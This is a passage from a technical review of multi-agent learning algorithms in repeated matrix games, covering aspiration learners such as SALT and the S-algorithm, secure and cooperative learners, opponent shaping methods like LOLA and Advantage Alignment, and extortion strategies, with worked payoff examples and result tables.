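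Unlike the S-algorithm, SALT can learn to resist pumping. It estimates the value of each aspiration level from the average payoff over the whole period that follows, so levels that leave it open to exploitation get low estimates.

Crandall and Goodrich prove that SALT is secure in all repeated matrix games, regardless of how the other players behave. They assume that SALT never stops resetting, that its estimates reflect any exploitation, and that its choices become less random over time. The maximin action always earns at least the security level, so SALT's estimate for an aspiration at that level eventually becomes at least as high as the level itself. If an opponent exploits SALT at higher aspirations, the estimates for those aspirations fall below the security level. SALT then chooses the security level as its aspiration more and more reliably, and plays the maximin action.

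The theorem covers only the pure-strategy security level, so it offers no protection in a game like matching pennies. In random games of pure conflict, SALT lost slightly to Exp3 and WoLF-PHC, which can learn mixed strategies. It still did a little better against both than the S-algorithm did. Crandall and Goodrich suggest that when SALT switches to safe play, it could use Exp3 instead of repeating its maximin action. This would combine a cooperative search with a stronger guarantee, but they left it for future work.

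Learned resets also help two copies of a learner cooperate, because the result no longer depends on their initial aspirations. In one test game, the fair bargain gives the first player 100 and the second 75, but the first player also has a safe action that always gives it 88. Two S-algorithm players whose aspirations start at their highest payoffs fail to reach the bargain, because the first player's aspiration drops to 88 and it settles on the safe action before the second player's aspiration has fallen to 75. SALT players learned to reset their aspirations to about 100 and 75, and reached the bargain.

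The tradeoff is that in random two-player games, SALT players took longer to settle than S-algorithm players, who settled within about 100 rounds. SALT also did poorly in the contribution game with many players, unless it learned more slowly. Because it can only settle on single actions, it can't take turns, so it fell short of the bargaining solution in Shapley's game.

### Recognising the partner

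If a learner knows everyone's payoffs, it can work out a fair or efficient outcome and then test whether its partner will accept it. Powers and Shoham's Manipulator (2005) first tries to enforce the Nash bargaining solution. As Crandall and Goodrich describe it, Manipulator continues if its partner learns to play its part of that solution. Otherwise, it switches to a rule that responds to the partner's past moves, and falls back on its maximin strategy if the rule earns it less than its security level.

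The 2007 paper sets three standards for learners in two-player games, each with a small margin for error where exactness is impossible:

- **Targeted optimality:** against opponents from a class that the designer chooses, the learner earns about as much as a best reply would.
- **Auto-compatibility:** two copies reach a Pareto-efficient outcome.
- **Safety:** against any opponent, the learner earns about its security level or more.

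Powers and colleagues proved that their new algorithms meet a general version of these standards for any number of players. One of them starts by playing one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another for just as long, which lets its copies recognize each other. An opponent that chooses at random with fixed probabilities almost never produces this pattern. The copies then agree on an efficient outcome and check that every player does its part. A copy that finds no one to cooperate with plays its maximin strategy.

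In a large collection of two-player games with payoffs between −1 and 1, pairs of this algorithm averaged 0.496. Pairs of Q-learners averaged 0.400, and players that always used their maximin strategy averaged 0.103. In four-player games, the algorithm averaged 0.559 and Q-learning averaged 0.340.

But much of this success depends on the handshake, which works only if other designers have adopted the same one. Another version starts by teaching its partner. It aims for an outcome that is good for itself and gives the partner more than its own security level, and it punishes the partner for refusing. This version did better against learners unlike itself, but it still needs to know the partner's payoffs, and the time it takes to learn a best reply grows very quickly with the length of the partner's memory.

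### Risking only what cooperation has earned

M-Qubed's loss tolerance is negligible over 300,000 rounds but would offer no protection over 100. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner whose budget for losses, called risk capital, starts at or near zero and grows with success. After each round, the learner adds to this capital its expected payoff, given what its partner did, minus its security level. The more capital it has, the more weight it gives to the belief that its partner will reward cooperation, and the less to the belief that its partner is an adversary.

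In the running dilemma, a tiny amount of capital can grow quickly. Suppose a learner is willing to lose only 0.01 points in total. Its partner defects in the first round, then cooperates in each later round with the probability the learner used one round earlier. Cooperating with probability *p* puts *p* points at risk, so the learner starts with a probability of 0.01. In the second round it defects while its partner cooperates with probability 0.01, which earns the learner 0.03 points more than its security level. It can risk these 0.03 points in the third round, 0.09 in the fifth and 0.27 in the seventh. By the eleventh round it can cooperate with certainty. Against a constant defector, it would have lost only 0.01 points on average.

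Roman and colleagues prove a general version of this. The amount of cooperation the learner can risk without breaking its guarantee can grow exponentially, so the payoff lost through early caution stops growing once the game is long enough. However, their cooperative partner responds to the learner's intended probabilities. A partner that can only copy actual moves would see the learner defect in the first round 99% of the time, and would then defect too. The learner would already have risked its 0.01, so it could not offer to cooperate again without breaking its guarantee.

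They then trained neural networks on this principle and called the method ARCTIC. They used a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, which was the running example with all payoffs divided by 4. The table gives total payoffs over 100 rounds. The security level is 25 in both games, and full cooperation would yield 75 in the dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt.

| Learner | Dilemma, with a copy | Dilemma, with an adversary | Stag hunt, with a copy | Stag hunt, with an adversary |
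|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Learner trained to expect cooperation | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

Against the adversary, ARCTIC came close to its security level in every case, while the learners that hunted stag without protection got almost nothing. But two ARCTIC learners with no initial capital barely cooperated in the stag hunt, because each waited for the other to take the first risk. An initial capital of 1, which let them take a small risk at the start, raised their payoffs from 27 to 73 and lowered ARCTIC's payoff against the adversary by only about a quarter of a point. Even then, ARCTIC earned much less with its copy than the unprotected learners did with theirs.

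Roman and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not ensure a fair share. A partner can keep most of the gains and leave the learner with slightly more than its security level. The method also requires the learner to know its security level and to recognise cooperation, which is harder outside simple matrix games.

### Learning fast enough to play with people

M-Qubed learns too slowly to be practical with people, who won't sit through thousands of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two M-Qubed learners still earn about as much as random players after 100 rounds. Crandall later designed S++, which learns much faster because it chooses from a set of ready-made strategies instead of building one from scratch. Each strategy plays one side of a particular equilibrium, as either a leader or a follower. S++ narrows down the set using an aspiration level and several models of its partner.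 *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) compared eight algorithms in self-play, and only S++ reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma within 100 rounds.

They then tested it with 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs. Each person played the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, Shapley's game and a less structured game with three actions per player. They played each game for 50 to 57 rounds against each of four partners: another person, S++, an older reinforcement learner and a program similar to tit-for-tat. Participants saw both players' payoffs but didn't know who their partner was. They earned $5 to $15, depending on their results.

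Two S++ players earned more on average than two people, who often failed to reach a compromise. S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other. When paired with S++, another S++ player earned more than a person did in all four games. In chicken, however, S++ starts by trying to bully its partner, and two copies sometimes took more than 50 rounds to start swerving.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues show that a learner can find compromises on a human timescale. But their experiment provides little evidence about the learner's security, because none of its partners was assigned to exploit it.

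### Would a self-interested designer choose such a learner?

A designer who wants the highest payoff should also consider how other designers will respond to the choice of algorithm. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, describe this as a learning game in which each designer submits a learning algorithm and receives the average reward it earns. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no designer can gain by submitting a different algorithm. This is a stricter test than success in self-play, because the result also depends on how well an algorithm built to exploit the learner would do.

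Powers and colleagues show that secure learners fail this test in chicken. Like the no-regret learner described earlier, a secure learner has to swerve against a program that never does, so that program gets 3.5. Two secure learners could therefore be in equilibrium only if each earned at least 3.5, which is impossible because their payoffs never add up to more than 6.

To deter the stubborn program, a learner would have to accept a loss. If it refused to swerve in a fifth of the rounds, leaving both with 1 each time, the stubborn program would average 3, no more than it would get from mutual swerving. But the learner would average only 1.8, below its security level of 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection both punishes the partner and protects the learner, so this conflict doesn't arise.

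Clifton and Riché built a learner that punishes uncooperative partners. It learns one policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and another that minimises its partner's reward. It uses a statistical test to compare the partner's moves with those of a cooperative learner, and if they don't fit, it punishes the partner for a short period. In a noisy prisoner's dilemma and a simple video game, two copies learned to cooperate. A program designed to defect whenever it predicted that the test would miss the defection also learned to cooperate, apparently because it came to expect punishment. The method requires the learner to observe its partner's rewards and the designers to agree on what counts as cooperation.

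In the evolutionary tournaments on random games with five actions per player, SALT took over a population that also contained the S-algorithm, Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and Exp3, and none of these could invade it afterwards. But SALT could spread among Exp3 players only if at least 10% of its matches were with other SALT players. A single designer whose agent would face only no-regret learners therefore has little reason to switch to SALT, although a small group of designers whose agents often meet each other would benefit.

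A purely selfish learning rule can also be a poor choice for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of learners whose strategies depend on the last round. Both try small random changes to their strategy. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. The other kind mostly keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when payoffs are nearly equal, and changes that reduce the difference when they are unequal.

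In their main game, a player can give up 1 so that its partner gains 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs and usually ended in mutual defection. When a fair-minded learner replaced one of them, most pairs cooperated. They did so even when both players started by always defecting, a state that two selfish learners never left. Because mutual defection gives both players the same payoff, the fair-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. It can then make its cooperation depend on its partner's behaviour, until cooperating becomes the selfish partner's best reply.

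The concern for equality also protects the learner in the running dilemma. The two payoffs there always add up to at least 2, so players with equal payoffs each get at least their security level of 1. Equality doesn't give this protection in chicken, because two drivers who never swerve get equal payoffs below their security level.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules evolve according to the payoffs they earned. Selfish learning won when players changed their learning rules about as often as their strategies. When learning rules changed more slowly, fair-minded learners regularly invaded, and selfish learning was no longer stable in many of the standard games. This is probably because the fair-minded learner's early concessions raise its payoff only after its partner has had time to respond. A designer who judges algorithms by their first results may therefore prefer the selfish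 one, even if the fair-minded one would earn more in the long run.

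## How do the payoffs of the game change the outcome?

Players using the same learning rule can cooperate in one game and settle on their security level in another. In 2008, Crandall and Goodrich had pairs of identical learners play seven games, with 50 runs of 200,000 rounds per game. They averaged the payoffs over the last 10,000 rounds of each run and compared four rules: the S-algorithm (the basic aspiration learner), Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and the no-regret algorithm Exp3. None of the learners saw the other player's moves, and the Q-learners had no memory of the previous round.

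The table covers five of the games. The highest payoff in each is 100, and the security levels allow for mixed strategies. The S-algorithm players started with an aspiration equal to their highest payoff and used λ = 0.99.

| Game | Payoffs | Security level | Nash bargaining solution | S-algorithm | Other three learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag: 100 each. Both hunt hares: 50 each. One hunts stag alone: −125, and 75 for the other | 50 | 100 each | 100 each | 50 each |
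| Chicken | Both swerve: 86 each. Neither swerves: 29 each. One swerves: 57, and 100 for the other | 57 | 86 each | 86 each | Usually 100 and 57 |
| Battle of the sexes | Agree on one player's favourite: 100 for that player, 75 for the other. Both insist: 50 each. Both give way: 25 each | 62.5 | 87.5 each, by taking turns | 100 and 75 | 100 and 75 |
| Shapley's game | One player scores 100 and the other 0, or neither scores | 33 | 50 each, by taking turns | 33 each | About 50 each |
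| Security game | One player has a safe action worth 88 (full table below) | 88 and 50 | 100 and 75 | 88 and 50 | 88 and 50 |

The stag hunt and chicken games here use the payoffs described earlier, multiplied by a constant. This makes no difference to the S-algorithm, because its aspirations grow by the same factor. However, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number and found that this affected how much language models cooperated, even though it leaves the equilibria unchanged.

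### The loss from cooperating alone

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two payoff differences determine which outcomes are stable for memoryless Q-learners that rarely explore. One is the temptation, what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. The other is the loss from cooperating alone, what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too.

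| Game | Temptation | Loss from cooperating alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | Mutual defection |
| Stag hunt | −25 | 175 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection |
| Chicken | 14 | −28 | One player cooperates, the other defects |

The stag hunt has no temptation, since leaving a joint hunt costs a player 25. The difficulty is the loss of 175. If the other player hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag is the better choice when

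100*q* − 125(1 − *q*) > 75*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

which means *q* > 7/8. Learners that have just started are nowhere near this level of agreement. Against a partner that picks at random, hunting stag averages −12.5 and hunting hares averages 62.5, so reward maximisers soon switch to hares. Even two Q-learners that both favoured the stag would have had little margin at the start. They explored in 20% of rounds, so each would have hunted stag only about 90% of the time.

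A smaller loss can reverse this result. Geng and colleagues simulated a stag hunt that pays each player 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. The threshold for *q* is then 1/3, so hunting stag is better even against a partner who chooses at random. They show that in such games, Q-learners that rarely explore spend more time cooperating than defecting in self-play. Their simulated learners hunted hare at first and switched to stag sooner when they updated from smaller batches of rounds, because luck then affected their estimates more.

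Two players using the S-algorithm need to hunt stag together only once to settle on it, because the payoff of 100 satisfies both and they repeat the choice. The S-algorithm doesn't compare the average payoffs of its actions, so neither player needs a partner that hunts stag seven times out of eight. As in the earlier stag hunt example, they have nearly 30 rounds to reach that first joint hunt.

The size of the loss still matters to these players, because large losses lower their aspirations faster. If hunting stag alone had a payoff of −1,000, they would have about seven rounds instead of 30, and roughly one pair in seven would not hunt stag together in that time. A λ closer to 1 would give them more time.

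### The temptation to insist

In chicken, going straight pays 100 instead of 86 if the other driver swerves, but 29 instead of 57 if the other driver doesn't. Going straight therefore pays better on average when the other driver swerves more than two thirds of the time. Two reward maximisers that start by choosing at random both learn to swerve more often, until going straight pays better for one of them. From then on, any difference between them grows, because the more often one goes straight, the more reason the other has to swerve, which makes going straight pay even better for the first.

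Most pairs in the 2008 experiment ended up with one player receiving 100 and the other receiving 57, its security level. *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall, 2005) reports experiments with the same game in which some pairs of Q-learners and some pairs of WoLF-PHC learners did learn to swerve together.

The S-algorithm avoids the lopsided outcome because the player who swerves alone doesn't accept a payoff of 57 while its aspiration is higher. It then chooses at random and goes straight half the time, which cuts the other player's payoff from 100 to 29. Once both aspirations have fallen to 86, swerving together satisfies both players.

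Temptation causes a different problem in what Crandall and Goodrich call the "tricky game". Its fair bargain gives the row player 100 and the column player 67, but the column player can get 100 by deviating. The row player then gets 0 and has a reason to change its action too, which gives the column player a reason to change back, so no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. WoLF-PHC and Exp3 players generally ended up choosing at random and averaged 50 each, while S-algorithm players usually reached the bargain.

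In a prisoner's dilemma, a memoryless learner always does better by defecting, however small the temptation. But the size of the temptation can affect how long cooperation lasts. Geng and colleagues studied a version in which a player can pay *c* to give its partner *b*. They found that two memoryless Q-learners with the same optimistic starting values can keep cooperating most of the time if their exploration rate satisfies

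ε < 1 − √(*c*/*b*)

The running dilemma has this form, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, plus one point that each player always receives. The limit on exploration is therefore about 42%. If *b* were 1.2, the limit would be about 9%.

The same mechanism keeps prices high between memoryless pricing algorithms, and in both cases it depends on the two learners' estimates moving together. Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defecting remains the better action throughout.

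### Outcomes that require taking turns

In battle of the sexes, two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. All four kinds of learners settled on one event and stayed with it. Each pair averaged 87.5, the same as if they had alternated between events, but one player always got 100 and the other always got 75. Both did better than their security level, so the only shortcoming is the unequal split.

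Averaging across players hides this inequality, and the same average can hide a much worse split in other games. Trembles partly remedy the inequality. In symmetric games of this kind, they occasionally move the aspiration learners of Chasparis and colleagues from one efficient outcome to another, which evens out the split in the long run.

Shapley's game is harder because the player who doesn't score gets nothing. It has three actions per player:

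| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 |
| **B** | 100, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |
| **C** | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 0, 0 |

S-algorithm players never settle in this game, because no cell of the payoff matrix satisfies both players when their aspirations are above 0. Their play is close to random, and each scores in about a third of rounds. Those wins keep their aspirations near 33, so neither player lowers its aspiration enough to accept a payoff of 0 every round. Updating aspirations more slowly doesn't help, because the players need to learn a sequence of actions, and the S-algorithm can only learn to repeat a single action.

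Q-learning and Exp3 each averaged about 50, although neither has the memory to plan a sequence of actions. One player wins for a long time while the other slowly learns which action beats the winner's. The loser then switches to that action and starts winning. Someone therefore scores in most rounds, which brings the average close to that of the fair bargain, but each player goes through long losing periods. M-Qubed remembers earlier rounds and can learn to alternate properly if its memory is long enough.

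Success in self-play didn't predict success in a mixed population. In Crandall and Goodrich's evolutionary tournament for Shapley's game, the S-algorithm made up 98% of the population after 1,000 generations, even though S-algorithm agents earn less playing each other than Q-learners do. In battle of the sexes, Q-learning took over the whole population.

### A safe payoff close to the bargain

Crandall and Goodrich designed the security game to test what happens when one player has an attractive safe action:

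| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| **B** | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

The row player gets 88 from A whatever the column player does. Both players would prefer (B, b), which pays the row player 100 and the column player 75. But the column player can get 100 by switching to a, which leaves the row player with 25.

Suppose two S-algorithm players start with aspirations of 100:

1. No outcome satisfies both of them. The row player accepts only (B, b), and the column player accepts only (B, a). As they move among the four outcomes, the row player averages about 65 per round and the column player about 73.
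2. The row player's aspiration falls faster. It reaches 88 after about 40 rounds, when the column player's is still around 90. The column player would need an aspiration of 75 or less to accept the bargain.
3. The next time the row player chooses A, it gets 88 and is satisfied. It never has a reason to change again, because A always pays 88 and its aspiration can't rise above that.
4. The column player can now get only 50 or 25. Its aspiration takes roughly another 150 rounds to fall to 50, and then it settles on a.

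Both players end up with exactly their security levels. The row player gets 88, giving up 12 points per round, and the column player gets 50, giving up 25. High initial aspirations help in the stag hunt because they keep the players from accepting too little. In this game, the column player's high aspiration makes it reject the bargain until the row player has stopped searching.

Starting the column player's aspiration lower solves the problem. If the aspirations start at 100 and 75, (B, b) is the only outcome that satisfies both players. They need about six rounds on average to find it, while the row player's aspiration takes about 30 rounds to reach 88. Crandall confirmed that S-algorithm players usually reach the bargain when they start just below its payoffs. But neither player knows the other's payoffs, so neither can work out these starting points in advance. SALT, described earlier,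 learned them by trial and error.

Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and Exp3 fail to reach the bargain for a different reason. Action a gives the column player a payoff 25 higher than b, whatever the row player does, so a reward maximiser learns to play a. The row player's best reply is then A.

#### How much the gap matters

For aspiration learners, the outcome depends heavily on the gap between the safe payoff and the bargain. Suppose the row player got 40 from A instead of 88. The one-shot equilibrium would still be (A, a), and reward maximisers would have the same reasons to choose it. But the row player would average about 46 during the search, so its aspiration would usually stay above 40. The column player's aspiration would then have time to fall to 75, and the two could find (B, b) even if their aspirations started at 100.

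A much smaller change to the payoffs can also keep the row player from settling on A. Crandall tested a version in which A pays 90 if the column player chooses a and 87.5 if it chooses b. The original game's safe payoff of 88 is also 87.5, rounded. A run of 90s raises the row player's aspiration above 87.5, so the next 87.5 falls short and the player starts searching again. This gives the column player's aspiration more time to fall. In this version, the S-algorithm reached the bargain from most starting aspirations, while Q-learning and WoLF-PHC behaved as before. An exploiter uses the same effect against an aspiration learner, but here both players benefit.

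Safe actions of this kind are also an obstacle for a later algorithm that, like the S-algorithm, uses only its own actions and payoffs. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) describes learners that are either content, and nearly always repeat their action, or discontent, and choose at random. In the long run, these learners spend nearly all their time at outcomes with the highest total payoff if they rarely experiment and the game is interdependent. In an interdependent game, any group of players can always change the payoff of someone outside the group. The security game isn't interdependent, because the column player can't affect the row player's payoff once the row player chooses A.

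The guarantee also requires everyone to use the algorithm. In Shah and Marden's example, one player in a prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, and the learner settles on defecting, although mutual cooperation would give the highest total payoff. They prove that no algorithm with so little information can avoid such failures in every interdependent game.

### Critical events

The row player's choice of A in the security game is an example of what Crandall and Goodrich call a critical event. This is a choice by one or more players that rules out some outcome for as long as all aspirations stay within a certain range. Within each range, the same outcomes satisfy the same players. Critical events can happen in several ways:

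- In a selection event, the players reach an outcome that satisfies all of them, and they repeat it.
- In a security event, one player chooses an action that satisfies it whatever the others do.
- In a collusion event, two or more players, but not all of them, settle on actions that satisfy them whatever the rest do.
- In a preclusion event, nobody settles permanently, but the players fall into a pattern that never includes some of the outcomes.

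They built another game to show how a preclusion event can block the best outcome:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 91 | 91, 15 | 91, 0 |
| **B** | 15, 91 | 100, 100 | 45, 91 |
| **C** | 91, 45 | 91, 30 | 30, 91 |

Suppose both players' aspirations are between 45 and 91 and they have just played any pair of actions other than (B, b). Exactly one player is then satisfied, and it repeats its action. That action is never B or b, because the row player is satisfied only when it plays A or C, and the column player only when it plays a or c. The players therefore never reach (B, b), which would give both of them 100.

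Players with initial aspirations of 100 have until their aspirations fall to 91 to avoid this trap. Until then, both choose at random and have a one in nine chance of finding (B, b) in each round. With λ = 0.99, they have about 23 rounds and a 6% chance of failing. This agrees well with the experiment, in which 3 of the 50 pairs failed. Players that started from random aspirations usually missed the efficient outcome.

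### Can the players always reach an efficient outcome?

Crandall proved that in every two-player matrix game, S-algorithm players can reach a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome from some starting aspirations. Raising λ towards 1 makes reaching such an outcome as likely as desired.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in games without preclusion events. If the players' safe actions already produce a nearly efficient outcome, settling on those actions does no harm. Otherwise, some efficient outcome gives both players clearly more than their safe actions guarantee. The players can start with its payoffs as their aspirations, and neither will accept a safe action before they have had time to find that outcome. Preclusion events need a separate argument. Crandall showed that in two-player games these events always leave some efficient outcome within reach, though it may be poor for one player.

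The theorem uses a weak definition of efficiency, under which an outcome is efficient unless another cell of the payoff table is better for every player. Even a cell in Shapley's game where neither player scores is efficient, because no other cell gives both players more than 0. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a fair bargain, or even a payoff above the security level.

With more than two players, suitable starting aspirations may not exist. Crandall and Goodrich generated random games to see how often this happens:

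- In three-player games with two actions each, 2.62% had no suitable starting point when there were only two possible payoff values, and 0.38% had none when there were ten.
- Adding a fourth player more than doubled the failure rate in two-action games with two payoff values, but made failures rarer in games with ten.
- With three actions per player, only a fraction of a percent of games failed, and with four or more actions they found no failures.

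With more players, there are more combinations of players that can block an outcome, while more actions tend to increase the number of efficient outcomes, which makes it harder to block them all. We can learn little about social dilemmas from these rates, because random payoffs seldom set every player's individual interest against the group's.

Even when suitable starting aspirations exist, the players have to find them. In random two-player games with five actions each, S-algorithm players whose aspirations started at their highest payoff earned only slightly less than the Nash bargaining solution, and more than any other learner. Those whose aspirations started at a random level between their security level and their highest payoff earned considerably less. High aspirations are therefore a good default when a player knows nothing about the game, even though they fail in the security game.

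## What changes when agents learn to influence each other's learning?

Most of the learners described so far adapt to their partner without considering how their own behaviour affects what the partner learns. Opponent shaping means taking this effect into account, as the player discussed earlier did when it steered a Q-learner's value estimates. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that shapes an ordinary learner usually leaves both better off than mutual defection would, but keeps most of the gain for itself. Two agents that shape each other can reach full cooperation, though this depends heavily on how they train.

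### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced an early shaping method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary policy gradient learner with parameter θ₁ follows the slope of its own expected payoff *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats its partner's parameter θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner instead follows the slope of *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step it expects its partner to take next. It assumes that the partner is an ordinary gradient learner with learning rate η, so the expected step is η × ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂. This step depends on θ₁ too, which gives LOLA's slope an extra term:

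∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first factor in brackets is how much the agent gains when its partner's parameter rises. The second is how much a change in the agent's parameter strengthens the partner's incentive to raise the partner's own parameter.

In the running dilemma, the extra term is zero if both players ignore history, because the partner then loses one point by cooperating whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that the agent remembers the last round. It cooperates with probability *k* after its partner cooperated, and always defects after its partner defected. If the partner cooperates at a steady rate *q*, the average payoffs are

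agent: 1 + 3*q* − *kq*

partner: 1 + 3*kq* − *q*

An ordinary learner lowers *k*, because its slope in *k* is −*q*. But the partner's slope in *q* is 3*k* − 1, so a higher *k* gives the partner more reason to cooperate, which benefits the agent. LOLA includes this benefit in its slope in *k*, which is −*q* + 3η(3 − *k*). If *k* is 0, *q* is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the ordinary slope is −0.5 and LOLA's is +0.4, so the LOLA learner starts to reward cooperation, which an ordinary learner never does.

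Foerster and colleagues tested this in a dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Over 50 runs, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. In matching pennies, pairs of LOLA learners settled on choosing heads and tails with equal probability. Ordinary learners ended up with nearly predictable strategies that an opponent could easily exploit.

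When a LOLA learner played the dilemma with an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner got −1.28 and the ordinary learner got −1.54. The ordinary learner still did better than it would have with a copy of itself. It would have done better still by switching to LOLA, since two LOLA learners got −1.04 each in the same test.

LOLA requires detailed information about its partner, including the partner's rewards and parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested it with and without access to the parameters in the Coin Game, in which two players, each assigned a colour, move around a grid and collect coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had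 to infer each other's parameters from behaviour.

LOLA's assumption about its partner is also wrong whenever the partner is another LOLA learner. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same problem, with each agent acting as if the other will yield. As a result, LOLA can move players away from a stable outcome that ordinary learners would keep.

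Assuming a more sophisticated partner didn't help in Foerster and colleagues' dilemma. A learner that expected its partner to use LOLA got −1.17 against a LOLA learner, which got −1.14. Both did worse than LOLA learners did when paired with each other. But this result covers only one way of exploiting LOLA, and Foerster and colleagues expected that others might exist.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA is impractical for large neural networks because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid simulating the partner's update altogether. Their method changes only the advantage, a number that policy gradient methods already use. An agent's advantage in a round, *A*, is how much better things went for it than it could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary learning makes actions with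 a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For agent 1 in round *t*, Advantage Alignment replaces *A*₁(*t*) with

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ × [γ*A*₁(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …] × *A*₂(*t*)

The sum in square brackets measures how well agent 1 has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. The extra term favours actions that help agent 2 when this sum is positive and actions that hurt agent 2 when it is negative. The discount factor is γ, and β sets how strongly the extra term counts.

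This works as an incentive because agent 2 values its earlier moves more highly if good results follow them. When those moves were good for agent 1, agent 1 should reward them so that agent 2 repeats them. The derivation assumes that agent 2 tries to maximise its own return and favours actions it values highly.

The running dilemma shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose both players start by choosing at random, so each expects 2 points per round. In the second round, cooperating costs the agent half a point relative to its average and gives its partner 1.5 points more than the partner's average. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the adjusted advantage of cooperating depends on what happened in the first round:

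| First round (agent, partner) | Agent's advantage then | Ordinary advantage of cooperating now | Adjusted advantage of cooperating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | +1 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| Defect, cooperate | +2 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Defect, defect | −1 | −0.5 | −1.7 |

An ordinary learner becomes less cooperative in all four cases. An agent with the extra term learns tit-for-tat, cooperating if its partner just cooperated and defecting if its partner just defected. Duque and colleagues found much the same pattern in neural networks trained on 16-round games. In the Coin Game, their agents cooperated with copies of themselves, and a player that always defected could not exploit them.

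Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term vanishes when the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. This avoids LOLA's problem of disturbing stable outcomes. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term can't lead two players out of it. They have to discover reciprocity while they are still trying both actions.

Another limitation is that agent 1 needs agent 2's rewards during training to estimate *A*₂. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), who apply the method to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, point out that the finished policy needs only its own observations. The requirement is therefore no obstacle for developers who train all the agents together or are willing to share reward data, but it is a serious one for a developer whose agent must keep learning among unfamiliar agents with unknown goals.

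The method is also somewhat less precise with more than two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula in which the agent multiplies its own recent results by each other player's advantage and adds up the products. The formula doesn't distinguish players who caused a bad result from those who didn't, so after bad results the agent favours actions that hurt the others as a group.

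### Extortion

A player can choose to reward cooperation only partially. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relationship between its own average payoff and its partner's. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a strategy that depends only on the previous round is enough to do this.

In the running dilemma, one such strategy is to cooperate 60% of the time after the partner cooperated and never after it defected. This is the reciprocating agent from the LOLA example with *k* = 0.6. If the partner cooperates in a share *q* of rounds, the extorter averages 1 + 2.4*q* and the partner averages 1 + 0.8*q*. Whatever the partner does,

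(extorter's payoff − 1) = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)

If the partner always cooperates, the extorter gets 3.4 and the partner gets 1.8. If the partner always defects, both get 1. The partner earns most by cooperating every time, so a learner that maximises only its own reward has no reason to resist, even though cooperating raises the extorter's payoff by three times as much as its own.

Neither player can fall below its security level of 1 here, whatever the partner does. The outcome (3.4, 1.8) is Pareto-efficient but far from the Nash bargaining solution. The product of the players' gains over their security levels is 1.92, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation.

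The extorter could take more by lowering *k*. At *k* = 0.4, it would get 3.6 from a partner that always cooperates and leave that partner 1.2. But the partner would gain only 0.2 points per round by always cooperating instead of always defecting, and a learner with noisy estimates might take a long time to notice such a small difference. At *k* = 1/3, that gain disappears. At *k* = 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat, and both players get 3.

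Extortion also requires a partner that can learn how its moves affect the extorter's later behaviour. Against a no-regret learner, which ends up always defecting, the extorter gets a payoff of only 1.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

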